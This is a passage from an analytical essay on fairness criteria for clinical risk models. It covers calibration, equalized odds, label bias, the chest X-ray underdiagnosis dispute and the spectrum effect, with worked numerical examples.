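Their objection to sufficiency is that rationing depends mainly on the order of patients, and that a model could be perfectly calibrated with the order completely wrong. The second claim is too strong. If a score is calibrated at every level, patients with a score of 20% have the outcome twice as often as patients with a score of 10%. A calibrated score can still be too coarse to be much use, for example if it gives everyone the average risk. The order can be completely wrong only if "calibrated" means something weaker, such as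 that the average prediction matches the average outcome.

The more persuasive part of the paper concerns comparisons between groups. Wang and colleagues propose a measure for events that happen over time, such as heart attacks or deaths. Let R be a patient's risk score and T the time until the event. For a patient i from group a and a patient j from group b, the measure is

xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ)

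xCI(a, b) is the probability that the model gives a patient from group a a higher score than a patient from group b, given that the group a patient's event comes first. Reversing the groups gives xCI(b, a), and a large gap between the two suggests that the model favours one group in the queue.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have one patient who will die within weeks without treatment and one who can wait for years. In group A, the urgent patient scores 90% and the other 70%. In group B, the urgent patient scores 50% and the other 30%. The model ranks the patients correctly within each group, so checking each group separately would reveal no problem. But the urgent patient in group B ranks below the patient in group A who can wait, so if two treatments are allocated by score, both go to group A. The measure is 1 when group A's urgent patient is compared with group B's patient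 who can wait, and 0 when group B's urgent patient is compared with group A's patient who can wait.

A calibration check would also have revealed this model's error, since a patient in group B with a score of 50% is certain to die soon. The example therefore supports comparing groups directly when they share a queue, but it does not show that separation is the only way to compare them.

The appeal to Rawls is also difficult because his difference principle allows inequalities that help the worst off, while separation allows no inequality between groups with the same outcome. Ladin and colleagues describe a diabetes risk model based on more than a million American patients with prediabetes, among whom Black patients had about a 35% higher risk than white patients. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest risk, Black patients would receive 31% of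 the places under a model that ignored race and 51% under a more accurate one that included it. Equal error rates would probably require moving some of those places to white patients at lower risk, which would be odd to justify as helping the least advantaged.

Wang and colleagues also apply the idea of allocation rather broadly. One of their examples is an equation that predicts kidney failure and helps decide who sees a kidney specialist first, and those patients may well compete for appointments. Another is CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score that helps doctors decide whether people with an irregular heartbeat should take drugs to prevent clots. These drugs can cause bleeding, and prescribing them to one patient does not normally leave less for another. The decision is therefore non-polar by Paulus and Kent's test, and the argument from scarcity does not apply to it.

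### Keeping the estimate accurate

Even where patients compete for care, a hospital can change who receives it without changing the estimate of how ill they are. In the example with 75% and 50% risks, it could openly reserve six beds for group B. A developer could produce the same result by inflating group B's scores, but doctors would then see 75% for patients whose real risk was 50%, and might rely on that number for other decisions.

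Doctors assess kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly is difficult, so they estimate it from age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. Earlier equations also included race, and gave Black patients a higher estimate than otherwise similar white patients. A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys and so gives a patient lower priority for a transplant. As Paulus and Kent point out, doctors also use the estimate to choose drug doses. A patient who may want a low estimate to get a transplant sooner therefore still needs an accurate one to get the right dose.

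Competition for kidneys is severe. Coots, Linn and colleagues report in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that the average wait in the United States for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years in 2021, and that more than half of the candidates on the list could expect to die or come off it before receiving one. After critics objected to the use of race in estimating kidney function, many hospitals began to report the non-Black estimate for every patient. Coots and colleagues argue that this made Black patients look sicker than they were and may have led to inappropriate diagnoses.

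They accept that policymakers might want more equal transplant rates, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker white one. But they think such trade-offs "should be confronted directly" and not hidden in an equation that doctors also use for other purposes. In their guidelines, Ladin and colleagues likewise treat accurate prediction and fair decision-making as separate tasks that call for different expertise. A prediction is only one input to an allocation, and another might be a wish to reward people who once donated a kidney and now need one themselves.

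Researchers also disagree about whether the equations that included race were accurate. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a review, cites work by Vyas and colleagues to claim that these equations systematically overestimated kidney function in Black patients and contributed to delays in reaching the transplant list. Coots and colleagues maintain that the equations were largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients. A better estimate would remove at least part of the unfairness if the equations did overestimate kidney function, but if they were largely accurate, giving Black patients higher priority requires a decision about allocation. Researchers have since replaced race with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, in an equation that Coots and colleagues describe as approximately calibrated across groups.

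In a second case, the American Heart Association's Get With The Guidelines score predicts whether a patient hospitalized with heart failure will die there, and helps hospitals decide whom to admit to intensive or specialist care. Black patients died less often in the data used to build the score, so they received lower scores. Critics worried that this would direct intensive care away from Black patients. Coots and colleagues reply that other patients may really have been at higher risk and had more to gain from the care.

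They also offer a possible reason for the lower death rate. Patients who had already seen a cardiologist at the hospital were more likely to get into its cardiology service, and Black patients were less likely to have seen one. The Black patients who were admitted may therefore have been unusually healthy and well cared for. If so, the score could underestimate risk in a safety-net hospital, which treats many people with poor access to care, and a Black patient there might lose a bed to someone less ill. A more accurate local estimate would correct this unfairness.

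In both cases, critics objected mainly to unequal shares of care rather than unequal error rates, but the advice of Coots and colleagues still applies. A hospital that rations care can measure how often it reaches the ill members of each group, decide openly whether a gap is acceptable, and, if it is not, change its allocation rule without misstating anyone's risk.

### When scans and specialists are scarce

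One objection is that patients almost always compete for care when they are being diagnosed. A positive result from a model often leads to a scan, a specialist appointment or a biopsy, and hospitals can offer only a limited number of these. A recent study of cancer screening in England supports this objection.

*Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a trial of a blood test for many cancers affected other patients' access to care. Eight regions of the National Health Service took part in the trial and 13 did not. Patients in the participating regions became more likely to have a delayed cancer diagnosis in the first year, even after adjustment for staffing and bed capacity.

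In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji attributes this to a fixed supply of scanners and specialists. The blood test put more people in the queue, but there were no more staff to examine them. More than 90% of patients referred for suspected cancer in the United Kingdom turn out not to have it, so most people in the queue don't have the disease. Ranji fears that diagnostic AI could have the same effect, although it is not yet clear that it leads to more testing.

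The study does show that one patient's result can make another patient wait longer, but this is still quite different from the example of the ten beds. If a model misses someone in group B, everyone waiting for a scan gets one slightly sooner, including other members of group B. The benefit passes from one group to the other only if the groups differ in who is waiting. A false alarm that ends in a biopsy also doesn't benefit a healthy person the way a place in a care programme might. Patients still want an accurate result, and a shortage of scanners gives them an extra reason to want few false positives in any group.

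The distinction is less clear when the queue is so long that some people never receive care, or receive it too late for treatment to help. Ladin and colleagues acknowledge that a non-polar decision can become polar when resources run short. The same cancer model might therefore be used to guide individual care in a well-equipped hospital and to ration care in a crowded one.

A practical way to tell whether patients are competing for scans is to ask how the hospital chose the decision threshold. They are not competing if the hospital flags everyone for whom a scan would probably do more good than harm and can scan them all in time. They are competing if it has 40 scans a day and sets the threshold so that 40 people are above it, because each scan then goes to one patient instead of another. In that case, if two groups have equal need but one gets more of the scans, the other can reasonably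 ask why.

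## Checking whether the recorded diagnosis is the disease

Counting the ill patients a model misses requires knowing who was ill. Developers usually take this from medical records, but records show only who was diagnosed. *Label bias* is a form of measurement bias in which the recorded label differs systematically from the condition it stands for.

Equalized odds cannot detect label bias, because its formula compares predictions with the recorded label. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 in group A but only 70 in group B, and a model learns to reproduce the records perfectly:

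| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| People with a recorded diagnosis | 100 | 70 |
| People the model flags | 100 | 70 |
| True positive rate according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| Actual true positive rate | 100% | 70% |

According to the records, the model makes no mistakes in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. Yet it misses 30 ill people in group B and none in group A. A better model that found all 200 ill people would violate equalized odds, because 30 of its correct flags would be false positives according to the records. Its false positive rate would be 30 in 930, or 3.2%, in group B and zero in group A. A developer who insisted on equal rates would have to make this model worse.

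Few models reproduce their records exactly. More generally, let r be the share of a group's ill people whom doctors have diagnosed. The actual true positive rate is then

TPR = r × TPR(diagnosed) + (1 − r) × TPR(undiagnosed)

and the records reveal only TPR(diagnosed). If a model finds 80% of diagnosed patients in both groups but only 40% of the undiagnosed patients in group B, its actual rate is 80% in group A and 68% in group B. A check against the records would show 80% in both.

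### Costs, blood tests and questionnaires

The best-known case of label bias in medicine involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the average of 3.8 among white patients.

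The algorithm's label was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Sicker patients usually cost more, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system all reduce the care that Black patients receive. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and race was not among its inputs. Its bias came from using cost as a measure of illness.

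They ran a simulation to see how much this mattered. Whenever a white patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Among patients who automatically qualified, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained new models on different labels from the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year.

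This algorithm rationed places in a care programme and did not diagnose disease, and the study examined calibration instead of equalized odds. The study also counted chronic illnesses from recorded diagnoses, which could be incomplete for Black patients. Its laboratory results and blood pressure readings are important evidence because they don't depend on a doctor having recognized the illness. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

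Label bias can arise in the same way when the outcome is a single disease. Coots and colleagues trained two illustrative diabetes models on about 18,000 adults from a national health survey. The label combined a blood test with participants' answers about whether a doctor had ever told them they had diabetes. If the label had relied on those answers alone, the models would have predicted diagnosis rather than diabetes itself, and might have underestimated the risk in groups with less access to care. They do not measure how much the two labels differ, but the direction of the bias is easy to predict, since people who never see a doctor cannot report a doctor's diagnosis.

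A label can also be accurate but too narrow. The Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for deciding who should take statins, predicted coronary heart disease, and Coots and colleagues report that it did so reasonably well for Black people. But it did not cover heart failure, which was more common among Black people than in other groups, so it was a poor guide to their overall cardiovascular risk. More recent equations from the American Heart Association include heart failure.

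Depression is a harder case because there is no blood test for it. Ganz, Holm and Feragen (2021), in *Assessing Bias in Medical AI*, describe two studies of how doctors identify it in men. In one study, men answered a depression questionnaire differently depending on whether they expected a diagnosis to lead to significant treatment, while women showed no similar pattern. Some depressed men may therefore be recorded as not depressed. In the other study, the prevalence of depression among men changed when the diagnostic criteria included aggressive symptoms.

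The questionnaire study suggests that some men conceal a condition that doctors already know how to recognize, while the study of aggressive symptoms raises the question of what should count as depression. If the usual criteria suit women better than men, a model could match every diagnosis and still overlook many depressed men. Ganz and colleagues point out that identifying such errors requires a sound label, which is missing when the diagnostic criteria are biased.

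### The chest X-ray dispute

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) started a dispute about what unequal error rates mean when the labels may be biased. The researchers trained models on three large public chest X-ray datasets, and on a combination of all three that contained 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured how often the models gave the label "no finding", meaning no sign of disease, to patients whose records listed a disease. They called this the underdiagnosis rate, which equals one minus the true positive rate for disease.

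Only one of the datasets, MIMIC-CXR, included race and type of insurance. In that dataset, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often even more common among people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Women and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates in a second dataset, CheXpert. In the third, ChestX-ray14, the highest rates were among men and patients over 80, but only 37 of the test images labelled "no finding" came from patients over 80.

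Groups whose disease was missed more often generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random error would increase both kinds of mistake, so the models must be labeling these patients healthy too often. They warned that a hospital using such a model to decide who sees a doctor first could delay care for people who already receive too little. They also acknowledged that their labels came from clinical records and were not an unbiased ground truth. They thought the models might be amplifying a bias already in the records.

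Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data. They said the groups might differ in characteristics such as age (*population shift*), in how common each disease was (*prevalence shift*), or in how accurately doctors had labelled their images (*annotation shift*).

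Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one decision threshold for everyone. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that differences in age and prevalence would then produce unequal error rates even if the labels were accurate. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on their race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A shared threshold usually misses more disease and raises fewer false alarms in a healthier group, the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had taken as evidence of selective underdiagnosis.

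They also objected that the study had split each dataset at random, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. An unfair model that had learned the doctors' mistakes might show no gap, while a fair model might show one because it correctly recognized disease that the doctors had missed. Blaming the model for a gap requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct. But then the training labels are largely correct too, and the model cannot have learned its bias from them.

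This argument is slightly oversimplified, because a model can amplify a modest bias in the labels. Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain shadow on their X-ray have a disease, but doctors record only 70% of the cases in group B. The recorded rate in group B is then 42%. If the threshold is 50% and the model can recognize the group, it flags everyone with the shadow in group A and nobody with it in group B. Some of the people it misses in group B have a recorded diagnosis, so a gap in error rates appears even when the test labels have the same bias as the training labels.

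Bernhardt and colleagues show that such a gap has several possible causes, but they do not suggest that the models were fair. The finding that the models missed more of the recorded disease in some groups still stands, but the error rates alone cannot show why this happened or how much unrecorded disease the models missed.

A second letter criticizing the study, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), followed, and *Nature Medicine* published a reply to both letters. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), by Glocker's group, examined part of the dispute and found gaps between races and between sexes in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The gaps shrank but did not disappear when the researchers resampled the test sets to correct for differences in population and prevalence, so those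 differences seem to explain part of the gaps.

The remaining gaps might come from errors in the datasets' labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had asked for audits of that software in different groups of patients. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a study that compared four such programs with three radiologists' judgement, using 692 cases from MIMIC and 3,665 from Indiana University. According to EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation*, overall accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3%, but all four programs did poorly on patients over 80. These errors could distort comparisons between age groups, though they do not readily explain why models missed so much disease in patients under 20.

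*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared eight radiologists' readings of images from 500 CheXpert patients and found that they did not disagree noticeably more about any one group of patients. It concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of its model's unequal performance. But radiologists would also agree if they all overlooked the same sign of disease, so this comparison is weak evidence about errors they share.

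The gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on both images and text. In MIMIC, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%. Groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms. Age groups also differ greatly in health, so the same objection applies to this result.

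### When biased labels leave a visible gap

In the example of the shadow on the X-ray, biased labels led to unequal error rates because the model could distinguish the two groups. If it can't, it learns a single recorded rate for everyone with the shadow. With equal numbers in each group, that rate is the average of 60% and 42%, or 51%. This is just above the threshold, so the model flags patients in both groups and the bias does no harm.

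Now suppose doctors record only half the cases in group B. The recorded rate in that group falls to 30% and the average falls to 45%, so the model misses everyone with the shadow in both groups. The under-recording has harmed both groups, but their true positive rates are still equal.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, use the term *subgroup separability* for how easily a model can identify a patient's group. They trained models to predict the group from the image and reported the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the back of the eye to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. For chest X-rays, it was above 0.9 for age, race and sex.

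They then introduced label bias by relabelling a random 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy in each of 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels. When separability was below 0.9, performance did not fall significantly. The altered labels were a small share of the data, and the models mostly learned the right pattern from the other group. As separability rose, performance fell further for the mislabelled group and usually changed little for the other.

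This gives some support to both sides of the chest X-ray dispute. X-rays reveal a patient's group so clearly that biased labels could well have caused the gaps that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. But the researchers in these experiments knew the original labels, and nobody has correct labels for the Seyyed-Kalantari study. When images reveal less about the patient's group, equal error rates are weak evidence that the labels are sound, because a serious bias could lower performance for everyone.

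Doctors are also more likely to miss unusual or mild disease, so a model may be able to learn which cases they miss even if it cannot identify the patient's group. The experiments of Jones and colleagues do not cover this possibility.

Label bias may deserve more attention than it gets. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reviewed published studies and found that 19% of the reported instances of bias concerned labels, while 38% concerned unrepresentative data. These figures measure how often researchers report each problem, not how much harm it does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared the effects by changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and, separately, reducing the group's share of the data. Changing the labels affected fairness considerably more, and it particularly affected the group's true positive rate.

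### The same problem for other measures

Replacing equalized odds with calibration would not solve the problem of unreliable labels, because calibration compares risk scores with the same labels. If doctors diagnose only 70 of the 100 ill people in a group of 1,000, a model that gives the group an average risk of 7% matches the records, although the actual prevalence is 10%. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was well calibrated for cost in both racial groups but badly calibrated for health. Overall accuracy has the same weakness, and demographic parity avoids it only because it does not consider who is ill.

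In one special case, the true positive rate is actually more reliable than the alternatives. Suppose again that doctors have diagnosed 70 of the 100 ill people in a group of 1,000, but that they missed the other 30 purely by chance. A model flags 80 of the 100 ill people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, and is equally likely to flag an ill person with or without a diagnosis:

| | Actual rate | Rate according to the records |
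|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80 / 100 = 80% | 56 / 70 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 90 / 900 = 10% | 114 / 930 = 12.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 / 170 = 47.1% | 56 / 170 = 32.9% |

The diagnosed patients are a fair sample of everyone with the disease, so the true positive rate is correct. The predictive value is much too low because 24 correct flags appear in the records as false alarms. This is a reasonable argument for equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates. The advantage disappears if the model tends to miss the same patients as the doctors, which is likely when it was trained on their diagnoses. Label bias is therefore a reason to distrust a comparison based on equalized odds, but it does not show that another measure would do better.

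### Finding a better label

The most direct solution is to test people for the disease whether or not a doctor suspects it, as the survey used by Coots and colleagues did with blood tests for diabetes. This is practical when the test is cheap and safe, but much harder to justify for a cancer that only a biopsy can confirm, since most of the people tested would be healthy.

Experts can also relabel existing data. Bernhardt and colleagues consider this the most effective remedy for annotation shift, and perhaps the only one. Relabelling hundreds of thousands of X-rays would be very expensive, but a smaller sample may be enough to check a model. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combined 500 radiologist-labelled images with 64,740 unlabelled ones to compare how well a model detected an enlarged heart in men and women. Using the unlabelled images reduced the variance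 of the estimated gap in true positive rates by 61%. The audit found similar false positive rates for the two sexes and a possible difference in true positive rates.

A small set of correct labels can also improve the model's decisions. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) introduced label bias into a model that classified breast density on mammograms. The true positive rate in the affected group was 0.898 when the researchers chose the decision threshold using correct labels, but 0.518 when they used biased labels. Developers with biased training data can therefore prevent some of the harm by setting the threshold on a carefully labelled sample.

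If only 1% of patients have a disease, a sample of 500 images will include about five cases, too few to compare groups. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of rare findings on chest X-rays, recommends reporting the number of cases and the statistical uncertainty alongside the share of ill patients missed in each group. If an image shows too little to make the diagnosis, radiologists who relabel it may repeat the original mistake, so the patient's later test results or health can be better evidence.

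When a condition has no definitive test, Ganz and colleagues advise developers to treat the recorded diagnosis as a proxy, choose it carefully and assess its influence. For depression, a developer could train one model on the usual criteria and another on criteria that include aggressive symptoms, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared several labels. If the two models flag very different numbers of men, the choice of criteria matters more than any difference in error rates between men and women under one set of criteria.

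A further option is to compare risk scores with a separate measure of how much care patients need. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, include this in a framework for evaluating clinical models before hospitals use them. It asks whether patients with greater need generally receive higher scores, and looks for a rank correlation of at least 0.70. It also calculates a gap for each group g:

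Δ(g) = average risk score in g − average need in g

A negative gap suggests that the model underestimates the group's need, and a gap of more than 0.10 in either direction counts as a warning under the framework. Bellibatlu and colleagues set three conditions for the measure of need. It must not depend on the training label or on anything used to construct that label, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the data used to train the model. Their examples include deaths after discharge and nurses' ratings of how ill patients are. The cost of care would not qualify, because it reflects the same barriers to access that the check is meant to reveal.

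The formula should be used with caution because risk and need may not be on the same scale. If the average risk score is 0.10 and the average need is 0.25 in every group, every group has a gap of −0.15, even though the model treats them all alike. Comparing the gaps between groups is therefore more informative than applying a fixed limit to each one. Nurses' ratings may also be biased, and a death after discharge may be unrelated to the disease. For these reasons, Bellibatlu and colleagues use the gap only to diagnose problems. If the result changes with the choice of need measure, they advise hospitals to look for a better measure, but they do not treat the result as a reason to reject the model.

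## Predicting the error rates an accurate model would have

Suppose a hospital has tested every patient for the disease, the labels are correct, and each risk score equals the patient's chance of disease given their data. Even a model this accurate will usually fail equalized odds.

### An accurate model with unequal error rates

Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. Everyone has a true risk of either 5% or 30%, the model reports it correctly, and doctors flag everyone whose risk is above 10%. Half of group A is at high risk, but only a fifth of group B:

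| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 5% risk | 500 | 800 |
| People at 30% risk (all flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| People with the disease | 25 + 150 = 175 | 40 + 60 = 100 |
| True positive rate | 150 / 175 = 85.7% | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 350 / 825 = 42.4% | 140 / 900 = 15.6% |

The model misses 40% of the ill people in group B but only 14.3% of those in group A. Healthy people in group A are nearly three times as likely as those in group B to get a false alarm. The model therefore violates equalized odds on both error rates, and each group is worse off on one of them.

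Yet the model treats people with equal risk equally. It flags everyone with a 30% risk and no one with a 5% risk, whatever their group. The 40 ill people it misses in group B all had a 5% risk, and it would also have missed them if they had been in group A. A flag also means the same thing in both groups, since 30% of flagged people in each have the disease.

The rates differ because the groups contain different numbers of high-risk people. Only people above the threshold are flagged, so the true positive rate is the share of a group's cases that occur among them. In group A, most cases occur in the high-risk half. Group B has so many low-risk people that they account for 40 of its 100 cases, even though each had only a one-in-twenty chance of being ill.

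A hospital can therefore work out what error rates to expect from an accurate model before it knows who is ill. If s is a patient's risk score, then in each group

expected TPR = (sum of s over flagged patients) / (sum of s over all patients)

expected FPR = (sum of 1 − s over flagged patients) / (sum of 1 − s over all patients)

In group B, the flagged patients' scores add up to 60 and all patients' scores add up to 100, so an accurate model would have a true positive rate of 60%. This predicted rate is a better baseline for group B than the other group's rate. If the model found only 45 of group B's 100 cases, the mix of patients could not explain why it found 15 fewer than predicted.

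Prevalence is 17.5% in group A and 10% in group B, so the incompatibility formula already ruled out having both equal error rates and equal predictive values. But error rates can differ even when prevalence is equal, because they depend on how risk is spread across the whole group, and prevalence is only the average risk. For example, a third group, C, might have 900 people at 5% risk and 100 at 55%. It would have 100 cases, the same as group B, but the same threshold would give it a true positive rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 60% and 15.6% in group B.

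### When the disease itself differs

A disease can also be milder in one group than in another, or produce different signs. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have studied this problem for decades as the *spectrum effect*, meaning that a test's performance varies with the kind of patients tested. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that sensitivity and specificity could differ between subgroups of patients, such as those whose disease differs in severity or location.

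For example, doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, but glucose varies continuously and every measurement contains some error. A person whose true level is 7.1 can easily get a result below 7.0, while a person at 12 almost never will. If most people with diabetes in one group are just above the cut-off, the test will miss a larger share of them than in a group with higher levels, even though it measures glucose equally well in both.

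Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a test of this kind. When they shifted the average level of the trait but kept the cut-off fixed, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%. Sensitivity also depended on the shape of the distribution. With 20% of people ill in both cases, it was 85% when the trait followed a single bell curve and 98% when the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated clusters.

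Other illnesses can cause false positives. Doctors use a blood marker called B-type natriuretic peptide to help diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs can also raise it. A group with more kidney failure will therefore tend to have more false positives for heart failure. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of tissue tests for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, notes that other illnesses can also cause false negatives, although researchers report this less often.

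These effects can be large. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which the likelihood ratio of a positive result (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) was 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure up to 140 and 3.8 in patients with higher pressure.

Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests and found a statistically significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in eight of them. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. They thought that something else, such as the range of patients, affected both prevalence and test performance, and that prevalence itself was not the cause.

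*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a much larger analysis of 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses, did find a pattern for sensitivity. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis, the odds of detecting an ill person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would therefore have about 85% and 81% in the highest. Sensitivity is likewise higher, and specificity lower, in group A than in group B.

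Murad and colleagues compared different studies, not men with women or one ethnic group with another, and they could not separate severity from other explanations, such as errors in the reference test. Still, doctors do not call a test unfair when its sensitivity is higher in a specialist clinic than in a general practice. If two demographic groups differ in the same way as the patients in those two settings, we should expect their error rates to differ too.

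### What the best possible model guarantees

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) put both mechanisms into a single framework. They asked which fairness criteria the best possible model, one that always returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs, would satisfy under various assumptions about how groups differ. Because they analyzed the best possible model, their results hold however much data a developer collects.

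They distinguish two causal directions. Sometimes the inputs help to cause the disease, as smoking helps to cause lung cancer. Sometimes the disease causes the inputs, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. In each direction, groups can differ in two basic ways:

| Setting | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Guaranteed if the model ignores group | Guaranteed if the model uses group |
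|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common the risk factors are | The risk that given factors imply | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Outcome shift | The risk that given factors imply | How common the risk factors are | Neither | Sufficiency |
| Label shift | How common the disease is | How the ill look and how the healthy look | Separation | Sufficiency |
| Presentation shift | How the ill or the healthy look | How common the disease is | Neither | Sufficiency |

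When both differences in the same causal direction occur together, the guarantees are the same as for outcome shift and presentation shift. Groups A and B show covariate shift if the inputs are risk factors that imply the same risk in both groups.

Sufficiency, under which a score means the same risk in every group, holds throughout the right-hand column. To see why, take everyone in group A to whom the model gives a score of 20%. Each of them has a 20% chance of disease given their inputs and their group, because that is what the score reports. So 20% of them are ill on average, and the same is true in group B. In symbols, with X for the inputs,

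P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = E[P(Y = 1 | X, A) | S = s, A = a] = s

Separation, which compares the scores of people with the same label, appears only once in the table. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in each of two equally large groups, but 20% of one group has the disease and 10% of the other. A model whose only input is the X-ray gives everyone with a shadow the same score. Separation holds because the shadow is equally common among ill people in both groups, and equally common among healthy people in both groups. It would hold even for a bad model that used only the X-ray.

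The shared score for everyone with a shadow is about 59%, but the actual risk is 67% in the group with more disease and 47% in the group with less. If the model is also given the patient's group, it can output 67% and 47%. These scores are accurate, but they violate separation, because an ill person with a shadow gets a higher score in one group than in the other. With a threshold of 50%, the model would not flag anyone in the group with less disease.

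Equal error rates are therefore assured only if people with the disease look exactly the same in every group, healthy people do too, and the model ignores information that would improve its predictions. The spectrum effect gives reason to doubt that the first two conditions often hold. Chest X-rays violate them, since a model can predict a patient's sex from the image alone. Pfohl and colleagues add that when the inputs reveal a person's group almost perfectly, a model predicts as if it had been given the group, so leaving sex out of the inputs would make little difference.

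Their results concern what each setting guarantees. Equal error rates can still occur by coincidence in a setting that doesn't guarantee them, for example if a difference in severity cancels a difference in prevalence, but a developer has no reason to expect this.

Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on simulated data. For each setting, they trained models on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on another 20,000. Some models ignored group, some used it as an input, and others were trained separately for each group. Using group information always produced scores that satisfied sufficiency, and it improved the predicted probabilities in every setting except covariate shift and a case in which the inputs already revealed the group. But it often raised sensitivity while lowering specificity, or the reverse, so a researcher who looked at only one of those rates could have mistaken a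 better model for a worse one.

The next analysis used census data from California, where the true causes of group differences are unknown. One task was to predict which of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000, and the other was to predict which of about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. Outcome rates varied widely between groups. In the income task, the share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20% of Hispanic adults to 50% of white adults.

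For health insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other inputs did not generally explain the gaps in performance. For income, the improvement was smaller and differences in the other inputs explained more of the gaps, so the income data were closer to covariate shift. Neither task is a diagnosis, but the experiment shows that the reason for a gap can differ between two outcomes recorded in the same census.

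In the income task, scores violated sufficiency for one group, which combined 8,910 Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the shared model fitted this group poorly because the group was such a small part of the data. Only the best possible model is guaranteed to satisfy sufficiency, so a real model may violate it for small groups.

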